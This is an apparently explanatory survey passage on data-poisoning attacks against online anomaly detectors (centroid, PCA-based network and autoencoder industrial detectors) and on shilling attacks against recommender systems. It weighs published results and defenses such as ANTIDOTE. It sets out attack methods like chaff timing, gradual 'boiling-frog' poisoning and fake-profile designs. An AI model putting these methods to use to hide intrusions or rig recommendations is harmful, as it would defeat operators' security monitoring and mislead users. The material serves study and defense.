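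The nearest-out rule looks more promising, but an attacker can choose his points with it in mind. The detector discards the stored point nearest to the new one, so an attack point should mostly replace another attack point and leave the honest ones in place. For each stored point, the attacker finds the position inside the boundary that would replace it and is as far ahead of it as possible in the direction of $A$. He then uses the position that is furthest ahead of the point it replaces. He also has to watch for honest points that are about to fall out of reach behind the moving boundary, because he could never replace them and they would hold the average back.

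Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 points drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. In every case the centre moved at a steady rate, which depended on the number of dimensions. In low dimensions, it moved about as little as the centre of a detector that forgets nothing. In 100 dimensions, nearest-out did worse than average-out.

The technical report *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives a rough geometric explanation. Each of the $n$ stored points sits in the middle of its own small ball, and together the balls fill the detector's sphere of radius $r$. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius in $d$ dimensions, so each ball has a radius of about $r\,n^{-1/d}$, which is roughly how far an attack point can get ahead of the point it replaces. With 100 stored points, this distance is $0.1r$ in two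 dimensions but about $0.95r$ in 100 dimensions. Going far beyond $n$ dimensions doesn't help the attacker further, because a best attack point always lies in the space spanned by the stored points and the direction of attack.

### Adapting and resisting

The window lets the centre follow new data faster, which makes the detector more useful but also easier to attack. Suppose a company redesigns its website, and normal requests shift to a new average that is close enough for the detector to keep accepting them. With average-out and a window of 1,000, the centre covers 95% of the distance to the new average after about 3,000 requests. A detector that starts with 1,000 points and never discards any needs 19,000 requests to move as far.

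These are almost exactly the numbers of attack points needed for $D = 3$. They match because in both cases the speed depends on how much weight a new point gets. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With a window of 10,000, the attacker would need 30,000 points instead of 3,000, but the detector would also take ten times as long to adapt to honest changes. Designers of neural memories that gradually discard old input face a similar choice.

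### Limiting the attacker's share

So far the attacker has supplied every new point, which is pessimistic, because honest traffic normally keeps arriving during an attack. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the new points. With average-out, each attack point pushes the centre forward by $r/n$. Honest points still cluster around the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by $Dr/n$ on average. The expected change per new point is therefore

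$$E(D_{i+1}) - E(D_i) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big)$$

The push stays constant while the pull grows with the displacement. They balance when $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$, and the expected displacement approaches this limit without passing it:

$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left(1 - \Big(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\Big)^{i}\right)$$

In this formula, $i$ counts all new points, including honest ones. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by about 0.05 radii, however long he continues. To reach $D = 3$, he would need 75% of the traffic. In general, he needs a share of $\nu = D/(1+D)$, which has the same form as Kearns and Li's threshold for learners that train once.

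This protects the detector much better than a long memory does, because the attacker can't reach a distant target however long the attack lasts. The length of the memory doesn't affect the limit. If the detector forgets nothing, each point moves the centre less, but the attacker's push and the pull of normal traffic shrink together and still balance at $\nu/(1-\nu)$. Forgetting only affects how quickly the detector approaches the limit. At a 5% share, a detector with a fixed window reaches 95% of the limit after about 3.2 windows of traffic, while one that forgets nothing reaches it after receiving about 22 times as much data as it started with.

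The limit applies to the average outcome, so a single attack may move the detector further. For a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. The variation shrinks as the window grows, but with a small window, an attacker who keeps trying may reach a target just beyond the limit.

### When the detector rejects honest traffic

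The calculation also assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. But as the centre moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside the boundary. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker's share of the data the detector learns from goes up.

This assumption matters a great deal for large displacements. The model puts all honest points within one radius of the original centre, so beyond $D = 2$ the detector would reject them all and learn only from the attacker's points. The 75% figure for $D = 3$ therefore holds only under the assumption, and without it the attacker would need a smaller share.

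Suppose a single number describes each item, and honest values are spread evenly over the range that the detector accepts at the start. If the detector rejects whatever falls outside its moving boundary, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it to about $D = 0.11$, twice as far as before. An attacker with more than 20% never reaches a balance and can move the detector as far as he likes. Most real traffic probably lies further from the edge, so the effect would be weaker at first.

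Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false-alarm rate, the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores an earlier safe version and can turn learning off for a while. With this safeguard, the expected displacement obeys

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If the attacker sends 5% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the bound is 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 for a detector that accepts all honest points. The proof also assumes that honest traffic is symmetric around the original centre along the direction of attack.

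To use the safeguard, the operator has to estimate the false-alarm rate before the new data changes the detector. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for perhaps 24 hours and updating the detector with it only once the estimate is reliable. In their experiments, they measured the rate on 500 normal requests they had set aside. Estimating the rate is harder for an operator, who doesn't know for certain which rejected requests were honest.

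With this safeguard, resisting attacks can again interfere with adapting to legitimate changes. A redesigned website raises the false-alarm rate, as an attack does, so the operator may cancel an update that the detector needed. Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit too low would keep learning switched off almost permanently.

### Tests on real web traffic

To check the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and drew a random sample of 2,950. They also took 69 attack instances from 20 real exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. They adjusted the attacks to resemble the institute's normal requests, for instance by changing the web addresses, and represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

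In one experiment, the attacker controlled all new data and the detector used nearest-out with a window of 250 requests. The attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the window (fewer than 90 requests) before the detector accepted the exploit.

The centre moved at about half the speed that the average-out formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to their approximations, which they needed because an attacker has to send a valid web request and cannot pick any point in space. Finding the byte string that best matches a given point is computationally intractable, so they joined pieces of normal requests in suitable proportions. The resulting requests are long and therefore conspicuous, but an attacker can keep the extra text from causing errors by putting it in a part of the request that the server ignores.

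The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so none of them required a displacement near $D = 3$. If a detector forgets nothing, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with distance, but this adds little protection over such short distances. A displacement of 0.18 takes 198 points without forgetting and 180 with a window (see the table above). Only the limit on the attacker's share makes much difference at these distances.

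According to the formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov tested both ends of this range by simulating attacks on the average-out detector:

| Exploit | Share needed, by the formula | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

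The predictions are very accurate, but the simulations drew honest requests from a fixed pool, so they met the assumption that normal traffic doesn't change.

Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of the traffic could be exorbitantly expensive on a highly visible site. That is plausible for a very busy site, but their own server received only about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could supply 15.2% of its traffic by sending about 2,600 requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. The operator of a site this size would have to limit each sender's contribution, because there is too little honest traffic to keep an attacker's share small.

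### Where the proofs stop

The most important gap in the proof is its assumption that the average of the honest points never moves. The limit on displacement depends on those points pulling the centre back to where it started, but operators retrain detectors because normal traffic changes. If that traffic drifts towards an exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover, and he can wait for this to happen. The formulas also assume a clean initial training set, so they give no guarantee if it already contained attacks.

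Kloft and Laskov also assume a fixed radius, arguing that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. If the detector learned its own radius, the attacker could poison that too, and might prefer widening the boundary to moving the centre.

With the false-alarm limit in place, the theorem covers only an attacker who pushes as far as possible at every step. An attacker who holds back whenever the false-alarm rate nears the limit might do better. The nearest-out results come from simulations and a rough argument about volumes, so they aren't guarantees either.

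Kloft and Laskov extend their results to kernel methods, which let a centroid detector draw much more irregular boundaries. But most learning systems don't work by averaging points. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived approximate upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do to a broader class of systems, in which the defender removes outliers and then trains a model on the remaining data. Each bound comes with a candidate attack that does nearly that much damage, so a defender can see how much of the predicted damage an attacker could cause on a given dataset.

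## Slow poisoning of network intrusion detectors

A centroid detector learns an average and flags anything too far from it. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) proposed a detector that also learns which measurements tend to rise and fall together. To hide from it, an attacker has to change that pattern.

The detector monitors a backbone network, the long-distance links between an internet provider's main sites. Among other things, it is meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with so much traffic that its service fails. The flood enters the backbone at one site and leaves at another. Ideally, the operator would measure the traffic on every route between sites, but the readily available figures are totals for each link, which combine the traffic from many routes.

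The poisoning experiments used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, the backbone of the American research network Internet2. Abilene had 12 sites and therefore 144 routes, counting those that start and end at the same site. Every five minutes it produced 54 measurements: one for each direction of the 15 links between sites, and two for each site, covering traffic entering and leaving the network there.

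### How the detector recognises normal traffic

The 54 link volumes from one five-minute interval form a single point $x$ in a space of 54 dimensions. A week gives 2,016 points. The detector learns from them by principal component analysis (PCA):

1. It calculates the average point $\hat c$ and subtracts it from every measurement.
2. It finds the direction in which the points vary most. A direction here is a fixed mixture of links, for example a group of links that get busy at the same time of day.
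3. It looks for the direction with the most remaining variation, at right angles to those it already has, and repeats this until it has $K$ directions.
4. For each new measurement, it removes the part that the $K$ directions can account for. The rest is the residual:

$$\ddot{x} = (I - VV^\top)(x - \hat c)$$

The columns of $V$ are the $K$ directions. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual, $\|\ddot{x}\|^2$, exceeds a threshold calculated from the residuals of the training data.

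Nelson explains that four directions capture most of the variation in Abilene's traffic because a few large flows dominate the links. A flood raises the volume only on the links along its route. The four directions usually fit that pattern poorly, so much of the extra traffic ends up in the residual.

To see how well this protects each route, Nelson calculated how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added there. On clean data, the median figure was above 1 for 99% of the routes. The exceptions were the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because their traffic lies close to the directions that the detector treats as normal. Without poisoning, an attacker could count on success only on those two routes.

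### Making one route look variable

Suppose the attacker already knows which route he will flood. He controls the site where it begins, perhaps through a compromised router, and sends extra traffic along the route while the detector is collecting training data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) call this traffic chaff in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The chaff is meant to make the volume on the route vary a lot. PCA chooses its directions by variance, so enough chaff turns one of them towards the route, and a later flood there looks like ordinary variation.

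A small example shows why the timing of the chaff matters. Suppose normal traffic varies in only one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, and the target route lies at right angles to it. If the detector keeps one direction, a flood of 30 units on the target route has a squared residual of 900.

If the attacker's chaff varies independently of normal traffic, the learned direction doesn't change until the chaff's standard deviation exceeds 10. But if the chaff rises and falls in step with normal traffic, even small swings tilt the direction. Swings half as large as those of normal traffic reduce the squared residual of the same flood to 720, and equal swings reduce it to 450. Steady chaff wouldn't tilt the direction, because PCA subtracts the average first.

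To time his chaff, the attacker needs to know something about the traffic. Nelson compared three attackers:

| What the attacker knows | How he chooses the chaff | Missed floods with 10% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adds a fixed amount or nothing, at random | Fewest of the three |
| Current traffic on his own link | Adds more when the link is busy | 28% |
| All traffic on the network, including future traffic | Solves an optimisation problem | 38% |

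The attacker who sees only his own link uses a rule called Add-More-If-Bigger. In each interval $t$ he adds

$$a(t) = \big(\max\{0,\; x_s(t) - \alpha\}\big)^{\theta}$$

where $x_s(t)$ is the traffic on his link, $\alpha$ is usually its average, and $\theta$ controls the strength of the attack. This needs no inside knowledge of the detector's current state.

The third attacker knows more than any real attacker could, and he can add chaff anywhere in the network. Nelson included him to find out how far this kind of poisoning could go. The approximate solution to his optimisation problem puts all the chaff on the links of the target route. One might have expected him to poison a larger route that shapes the learned directions, and then flood a smaller route that shares some of its links. The result suggests that the local attacker is limited more by his poor view of the traffic than by the number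 of links he can access.

### What the Abilene experiments found

Nelson trained the detector on one week of August 2004 and tested it on the next. He simulated 290,304 attacks, one flood of the same size on each of the 144 routes in each of the 2,016 intervals. After training on clean data, the detector raised no alarm for 3.67% of them. It missed 28% when the local attacker's chaff had raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10% during training.

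Published accounts of this result differ somewhat. Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that adding 10% more traffic raised the share of attacks missed sixfold, from 4% to 24%, and that adding 4% was enough to double it. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* gives a sevenfold increase, and Nelson's figures amount to nearly eightfold. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion, but the 24% figure is best read as "about a quarter".

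The 10% applies to the links that the target route uses. These links usually carry many other routes as well, so traffic on the target route itself may have to grow by much more than 10%. An operator who could measure routes separately might notice this, but the detector exists partly because such measurements are hard to get.

Changing the alarm threshold to make the poisoned detector more sensitive can't repair it. Nelson tried every possible threshold and compared the detected floods with the false alarms at each one. With 10% chaff, the trade-off was much worse than before the poisoning, and with 20%, the detector was close to guessing at random.

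Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more than four directions doesn't help. This is unsurprising, since each added direction enlarges the set of patterns the detector accepts. Traffic also varies less along each added direction than along the earlier ones, so chaff can displace the added direction more easily.

These experiments favour the detector in one respect, because Nelson chose the two weeks in which it missed the fewest attacks. His estimates of false alarms may be slightly too low. The recordings could contain real but unlabelled anomalies, so when counting false alarms he excluded the 1% of intervals on each route whose traffic was furthest from a smoothed trend.

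### Raising the dose each week

Operators typically retrain the detector every week. An attacker who plans ahead, say for an election or the Super Bowl, can spread the poisoning over several weeks of retraining. Nelson and his colleagues call this a boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that is slowly brought to a boil.

In their version, the operator trains each new detector on the previous week's traffic alone, after removing every interval that the old detector flagged. This cleaning might remove a large first dose of chaff, so the attacker begins with a small one, most of which gets through. The next detector learns from that dose and tolerates a slightly larger one. The attacker raises the dose each week, then stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

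The attacker needs to increase the poisoning slowly only to get past the cleaning step. Because the training window is one week long, none of the original clean traffic remains in the data after the second retraining. It influences later detectors only through which traffic earlier detectors kept. In a centroid detector with a long memory, by contrast, old data slow the attacker down for as long as the attack lasts.

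Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that an attacker who raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection. If the 5% refers to all traffic on the poisoned links, they carry about 16% more at the end than at the beginning. Nelson's dissertation instead applies the growth rate to the chaff, the traffic the attacker adds. The attacker then adds only 10% more chaff in the third week than in the first, and the result depends mostly on how much the attacker added at first. The 50% figure is therefore good evidence that gradual poisoning works, but it doesn't reliably show how much traffic the attack needs.

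Nelson tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates caused many more missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes this trade-off as favourable to the attacker, who needs much less chaff if the attack runs moderately longer.

### ANTIDOTE

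Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defense that changes how the detector learns and leaves all the data in place. Ordinary PCA is easy to poison because variance squares every deviation, which gives a few large bursts enormous weight. ANTIDOTE measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|\,r_i - \mathrm{median}(r)\,\big|$$

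The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a median of 10. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 40.

ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the MAD is largest. No efficient method finds them exactly, so it uses an existing search procedure called PCA-GRID. The procedure starts with a candidate direction, tries a grid of angles between it and each axis, keeps the best angle, and then searches a narrower range around it. After finding a direction, it removes that direction from the data and starts again. ANTIDOTE also replaces the average point $\hat c$ with a kind of median, which outliers affect less.

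The group also had to change the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but the Abilene data had more large residuals than a bell curve predicts. Combined with PCA-GRID, the old formula set the threshold far too low and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and width from medians so that an attacker can't easily shift the threshold either.

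The new detector missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA at any level of chaff, and the two performed almost equally well on clean data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) add in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the robust detector keeps a much lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

Half of 28% is still about 14%, nearly four times the rate without poisoning. The MAD's well-known guarantee is that an attacker must control half of the data points to push it to any value he likes. But a data point here is a time interval, and Add-More-If-Bigger adds some chaff whenever the link is busier than average, which could be close to half of all intervals. The guarantee may therefore offer little protection against this attacker, and it doesn't rule out the smaller shifts that are enough to hide a flood.

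Nelson designed the chaff to inflate variance, which ANTIDOTE no longer uses to choose its directions. An attacker who knew this would presumably try something else, such as spreading moderate amounts of chaff over most of the week. The measured gain is therefore best treated as applying to an attacker who hasn't adapted.

Nelson notes that even without an attacker, a badly chosen number of directions can limit PCA's effectiveness, and routing outages can distort what it learns. He thought ANTIDOTE might also help with outages, but did not test this.

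### Neural detectors in industrial plants

PCA compresses each measurement into $K$ numbers and checks how much the compression loses. An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network, which learns to compress its input into a shorter code and rebuild the input from that code. It rebuilds familiar patterns accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. Because the network isn't restricted to straight-line relationships, it can describe normal behavior much more closely than PCA can.

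Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoder-based detectors that protect industrial control systems, such as the computers that run a water treatment plant. Sensors report water levels and flow rates to a controller, which operates the pumps and valves, and the detector checks whether the readings are physically consistent with each other. The operator periodically retrains the detector on new readings that raised no alarm.

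The assumed attacker controls a sensor or its cable. He wants to report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector would normally flag that reading, so he first sends milder false readings to shift what it has learned. He knows everything about the detector, including its weights and when it retrains, but he can't send the controller and the detector different readings.

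The simpler of their two attacks is interpolation:

1. Start from a normal signal and go half of the way towards the planned attack.
2. If the detector raises an alarm at this signal, take a smaller step.
3. If it doesn't, add the signal to the training data and retrain the detector.
4. Test whether the planned attack now passes. If it doesn't, continue from the last accepted signal.

Sometimes the poisoned data changes the detector so much that it starts flagging normal data. The attacker then mixes in clean signals until the false alarms stop.

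The other attack calculates the most useful change to each poison signal. This is difficult because the signal affects the planned attack only through the weights that the network learns from it. In symbols, if $x_c$ is the poison signal, $w^\star$ the trained weights and $L$ the detector's error on the planned attack, the attacker needs

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = \left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

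To get the first factor, he runs the training backwards. Each training step subtracted a small multiple of a gradient from the weights, so he adds it back, one step at a time, and tracks how the poison signal influenced each step. This takes far more computation than interpolation.

On artificial wave signals, the attacks worked within narrow limits. The waves ranged from -1 to 1, and the detector tolerated errors of up to 0.2. When the detector processed each wave in one piece, interpolation could hide attacks of up to 0.4, only twice the tolerated error.

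Kravchik and Shabtai then used SWaT, a dataset from a small water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. It contains 51 sensor and actuator signals, recorded every second for seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. They picked ten attacks that falsify sensor readings, seven of which concern the water level in a tank. Neither algorithm hid any of the ten. The researchers left out five other such attacks because the signals involved had changed too much between the training and test periods for the detector to model them well.

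The task is hard for the attacker for several reasons. The detector examines short, overlapping windows of data, so one false reading appears in many windows and has to look plausible in all of them. The reading also has to agree with those from related sensors that the attacker may not control. Success is also harder to achieve than in the Abilene experiments. There, an attacker could still make progress if the cleaning step removed some of his chaff, and Nelson measured the average share of floods that got through. Here, neither the poison nor the particular attack it prepares for can raise a single alarm.

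For these reasons, the results don't show that autoencoders resist poisoning better than PCA. Nobody in these studies attacked both detectors on the same data with the same goal. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that neural detectors in physical systems are more robust than those used for malware or images. This is plausible because the laws of physics limit what a reading can be, but a better algorithm might still succeed in the ten cases where two algorithms failed.

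*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), the extended study, has a more cautious title and presents the same two algorithms as effective. It tests them on more datasets, different network designs and a simulation of a chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. Anyone who cites the 2020 paper as proof that online autoencoders are safe should therefore cite the 2022 study too.

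The simulation matters because a recording can't react to false data. In a running plant, the controller responds to each poisoned reading by opening a valve or changing a pump's speed. Other sensors then register the effects, which can expose the poison or work against the attacker's plan. Kravchik and colleagues found this to be an obstacle to poisoning. The SWaT attacks failed even though they used recorded data and so didn't face this obstacle.

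Other parts of the 2022 study are less reassuring. To avoid false alarms, the detector it describes raises an alarm only if the error exceeds the threshold at every moment of a detection window. Formally, it compares the threshold with

$$g = \min_{k}\,\|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|_\infty$$

where $x_k$ is the set of readings at moment $k$ of the window, $\hat x_k$ is the network's reconstruction, and the double bars pick out the sensor with the largest error. A single moment below the threshold is enough to prevent the alarm. This makes sense for noisy equipment, but it gives an attacker some room.

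Kravchik and colleagues also argue that an attacker wouldn't need to know the retraining schedule. He could estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait longer than that between doses. Spare sensors wouldn't necessarily stop him, because they tend to share the same location, protection and supplier, so he could attack them all.

Switching off the learning can leave a detector out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two recordings made at the same test plant at different times. The plant's behavior had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older data was useless.

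### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The attackers in all these experiments were researchers working with recorded or simulated data. There are few public reports of anyone poisoning a network or industrial detector in service. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a successful attack produces no alarm, and an operator who later discovers a missed flood may have no reason to suspect the training data. But such attacks may also be rare, because they take weeks of preparation and some knowledge of the victim's detector, and many attackers can do enough damage without hiding.

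Assuming a well-informed attacker is more realistic for industrial plants than for most targets. Kravchik and colleagues point out that state-sponsored groups commonly attack such plants and might well obtain the details of a detector.

Nelson does offer one possible real-world case of poisoning, though it concerns spam filters. He reproduces four emails that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, all containing long runs of words and no advertisement. Three are full of rare words such as "chemisorb" and "asparagine" and resemble the emails in the Berkeley group's dictionary attack. The fourth repeats common words many times, perhaps to get past rules against messages with too many different words.

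Nelson considers this strong evidence that some of the messages may have been attacks on his colleagues' filter. They could also have been failed advertisements, in which a spammer's software added the padding but left out the sales pitch. He saw far too few of them to affect a service the size of Gmail.

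## Fake ratings and clicks in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which films, books or products to show each user. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings of other people with similar tastes. This method assumes that the ratings come from real people, so a seller can poison it with ratings from fake accounts. A few dozen accounts may be enough, and the seller can gain customers as soon as the poisoning works, whereas an attacker who poisons an intrusion detector may spend weeks preparing to hide a single attack.

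An attacker can open fake accounts, give each one a plausible set of ratings, and add an extreme rating for the item he wants to promote or demote. Researchers call this shilling or profile injection. A push attack raises an item's predicted ratings, and a nuke attack lowers them. A fake reviewer supplies both the example and its label, whereas the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments did not control how users labelled his mail.

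### Predicting a rating from neighbours

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked the classic version of collaborative filtering. They worked at GroupLens, the University of Minnesota group that ran the film recommender MovieLens. To predict how user $u$ would rate film $i$, the system computes

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

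The sum runs over $u$'s neighbours, the $k$ most similar users who have rated the film. The weight $w_{u,v}$ measures how similar user $v$ is to $u$, based on the correlation between their ratings. The two users' average ratings are $\bar r_u$ and $\bar r_v$. The formula subtracts each neighbour's average because some people rate everything generously and others harshly.

Suppose a user's average rating is 3.6, and five genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, rated a film one point below their own averages. The fraction is $-2.5/2.5 = -1$, so the system predicts 2.6. Now an attacker adds three fake profiles with a similarity of 0.6, which rate the film two points above their averages. The fraction becomes

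$$\frac{5(0.5)(-1) + 3(0.6)(2)}{5(0.5) + 3(0.6)} = \frac{1.1}{4.3} \approx +0.26$$

and the prediction rises to about 3.9. The fake profiles hold 42% of the weight in this average. People who aren't neighbours have no weight, so a service with a million users isn't automatically safer than one with a thousand.

If the system uses only five neighbours, the fake profiles also push out three genuine ones, and the prediction rises to about 4.5. For this reason, a reviewer of Lam and Riedl's paper suspected that its neighbourhood of 20 users was too small. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours and found very little difference, though the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall.

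The attacker's main difficulty is getting the system to treat fake users as neighbours of real ones. Two users who have rated only a few films in common may agree by chance, so the system scales down their similarity. The usual rule multiplies a correlation of 0.9 based on ten shared films by 10/50, which reduces it to 0.18. Lam and Riedl's fake users avoided this reduction by rating every film on the site.

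### Designing a fake profile

In a push attack, every fake profile gives the target the highest possible rating. The attacks differ in how the profile rates everything else:

| Attack | Ratings for other items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, centred on the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Random, centred on each item's own average | The average rating of each item he rates |
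| Bandwagon | Highest for a few best-sellers, random for the rest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Highest for items that one group likes, usually lowest for the rest | What that group likes |

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes the effort of acquiring this knowledge from the effort of submitting the ratings. The average attack can take less of both than its use of every item's average rating suggests. MovieLens displayed those averages, and Mobasher and colleagues found that the attack could be just as successful when the fake users rated only a small subset of the items. The bandwagon attack needs no data from the site. Its fake users rate popular items, which an attacker can find on public best-seller lists, so each fake profile shares rated items with many real users.

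Fake users are hardest to tell from real ones when an attacker copies real profiles. *Collaborative recommendation* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2004) examines how well recommenders cope with noisy ratings, including deliberate noise. It distinguishes the accuracy of recommendations from their stability, meaning how much they change when someone adds such ratings. In the paper's attack, each fake user is a copy of a genuine profile with a high rating for the target item added. Mobasher and colleagues consider this the least practical attack because an outsider rarely has access to complete profiles, but it is useful for proving that the algorithm is unstable.

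### A hundred fake users on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. They chose 22 target films, from one that nobody had rated to one with 2,654 ratings, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They also tested a second algorithm, which compares items instead of users. The table gives the average rise in the targets' predicted ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

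| Push attack | User-based algorithm | Item-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 users, random | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 25 users, average | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 users, random | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 100 users, average | 1.30 | 0.47 |

A higher predicted rating matters only if users then see the film. The median MovieLens user stopped browsing recommendations within the first 40, so Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. With the user-based algorithm, the count averaged 0.57 before the attack and roughly 11, half of all the targets, after a hundred fake users carried out the "average attack". With the item-based algorithm, the count never averaged much above one under any attack.

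The hundred accounts made up 1.3% of all users, but each one rated every film, so together they supplied about a quarter of the ratings. This resembles the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which 2% of the messages contained most of the words. Lam and Riedl concede that an operator could easily catch these accounts by looking for users with far too many ratings, and expect real attacks to be subtler.

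Operators who watched only overall accuracy might miss the attacks. The average error of the predictions never rose by more than 0.023 points, because the attacks targeted only 22 of 3,404 films. But researchers often treat a difference of that size between two algorithms as significant, so Lam and Riedl left open whether average error could reveal an attack.

Films with few ratings were much easier to push into the top 40 under the user-based algorithm. Only people who have rated a film can act as neighbours for it, so a new or obscure film has few real neighbours to outweigh the fake ones. Rare words in a spam filter are vulnerable for the same reason. This weakness is awkward for shops because sellers have the most to gain from promoting new products.

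A successful push attack may also lead honest users to rate the promoted item higher. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards the predictions they saw. It was unclear whether the participants had really changed their minds, but the system would learn from the shifted ratings either way. Some of the attack's influence would then remain after the fake accounts were deleted.

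### Aiming at the likely buyers

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based algorithms. These predict a rating from the user's own ratings of similar items:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j s_{i,j}}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, and the sum runs over the items most similar to $i$ that the user has rated. An attacker can change only which items the system treats as similar, not a genuine user's ratings, and for most items the honest ratings limit how much he can change the similarities.

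Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for this algorithm. An attacker who wants to sell a horror film makes it look similar to films that horror fans already love. The similarity formula adds up, over all users who rated both items, the product of the two ratings' distances from the user's own average. (It then divides by a term that keeps the result between -1 and 1.)

A fake profile might give 5 to the target and to five famous horror films, and 1 to 94 other films. Its average rating is 1.24, so it adds $3.76^2$, or about 14, to the sum for the target and each horror film. If it gave the 94 other films a 3 instead, it would add only about 3.5. An honest fan who rates both films one point above their average adds 1. The low ratings therefore make each fake profile count for more, but they also make it look very odd.

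*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) tested an attack on a smaller MovieLens collection, with 943 users. The attack targeted users who had rated any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* at least 4. About ten fake profiles, or 1% of the user base, raised the item-based predictions for this group by 0.6 points. The average effect over all users was unremarkable, so a test that reports only that average would make the attack look weak.

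Linden (2007), in *Attacking recommender systems*, argues that spammers have less reason to target personalised recommendations than a list of the most popular items, such as the one on the news site Digg. Everyone sees a popularity list, while a manipulated recommendation reaches only users whose neighbourhoods include the fake profiles. It does reach fewer people, but the segment attack reaches those most likely to buy, and a seller of horror films gains little from reaching gardeners.

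The DePaul group's longer study, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that both user-based and item-based algorithms are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, but found item-based algorithms far more robust overall, according to passages that Linden quotes. It suggests that hybrid systems, which also compare the content of the items, may be more robust still. This is plausible because a fake reader can't change a book's genre or author.

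### Clicks on live services

All these experiments used recorded ratings, but there are also reports of abuse on live services. Lam and Riedl mention that Amazon had found its recommenders open to abuse on at least two occasions, and that eBay was continually dealing with users who bought good feedback from each other. The Amazon case people usually cite dates from 2002 and concerns the site's list of what customers "also shopped for". Lam and Riedl don't explain how anyone manipulated Amazon's recommendations. These cases are evidence that people tried and sometimes succeeded, but we can't tell from them how many visits or accounts it took.

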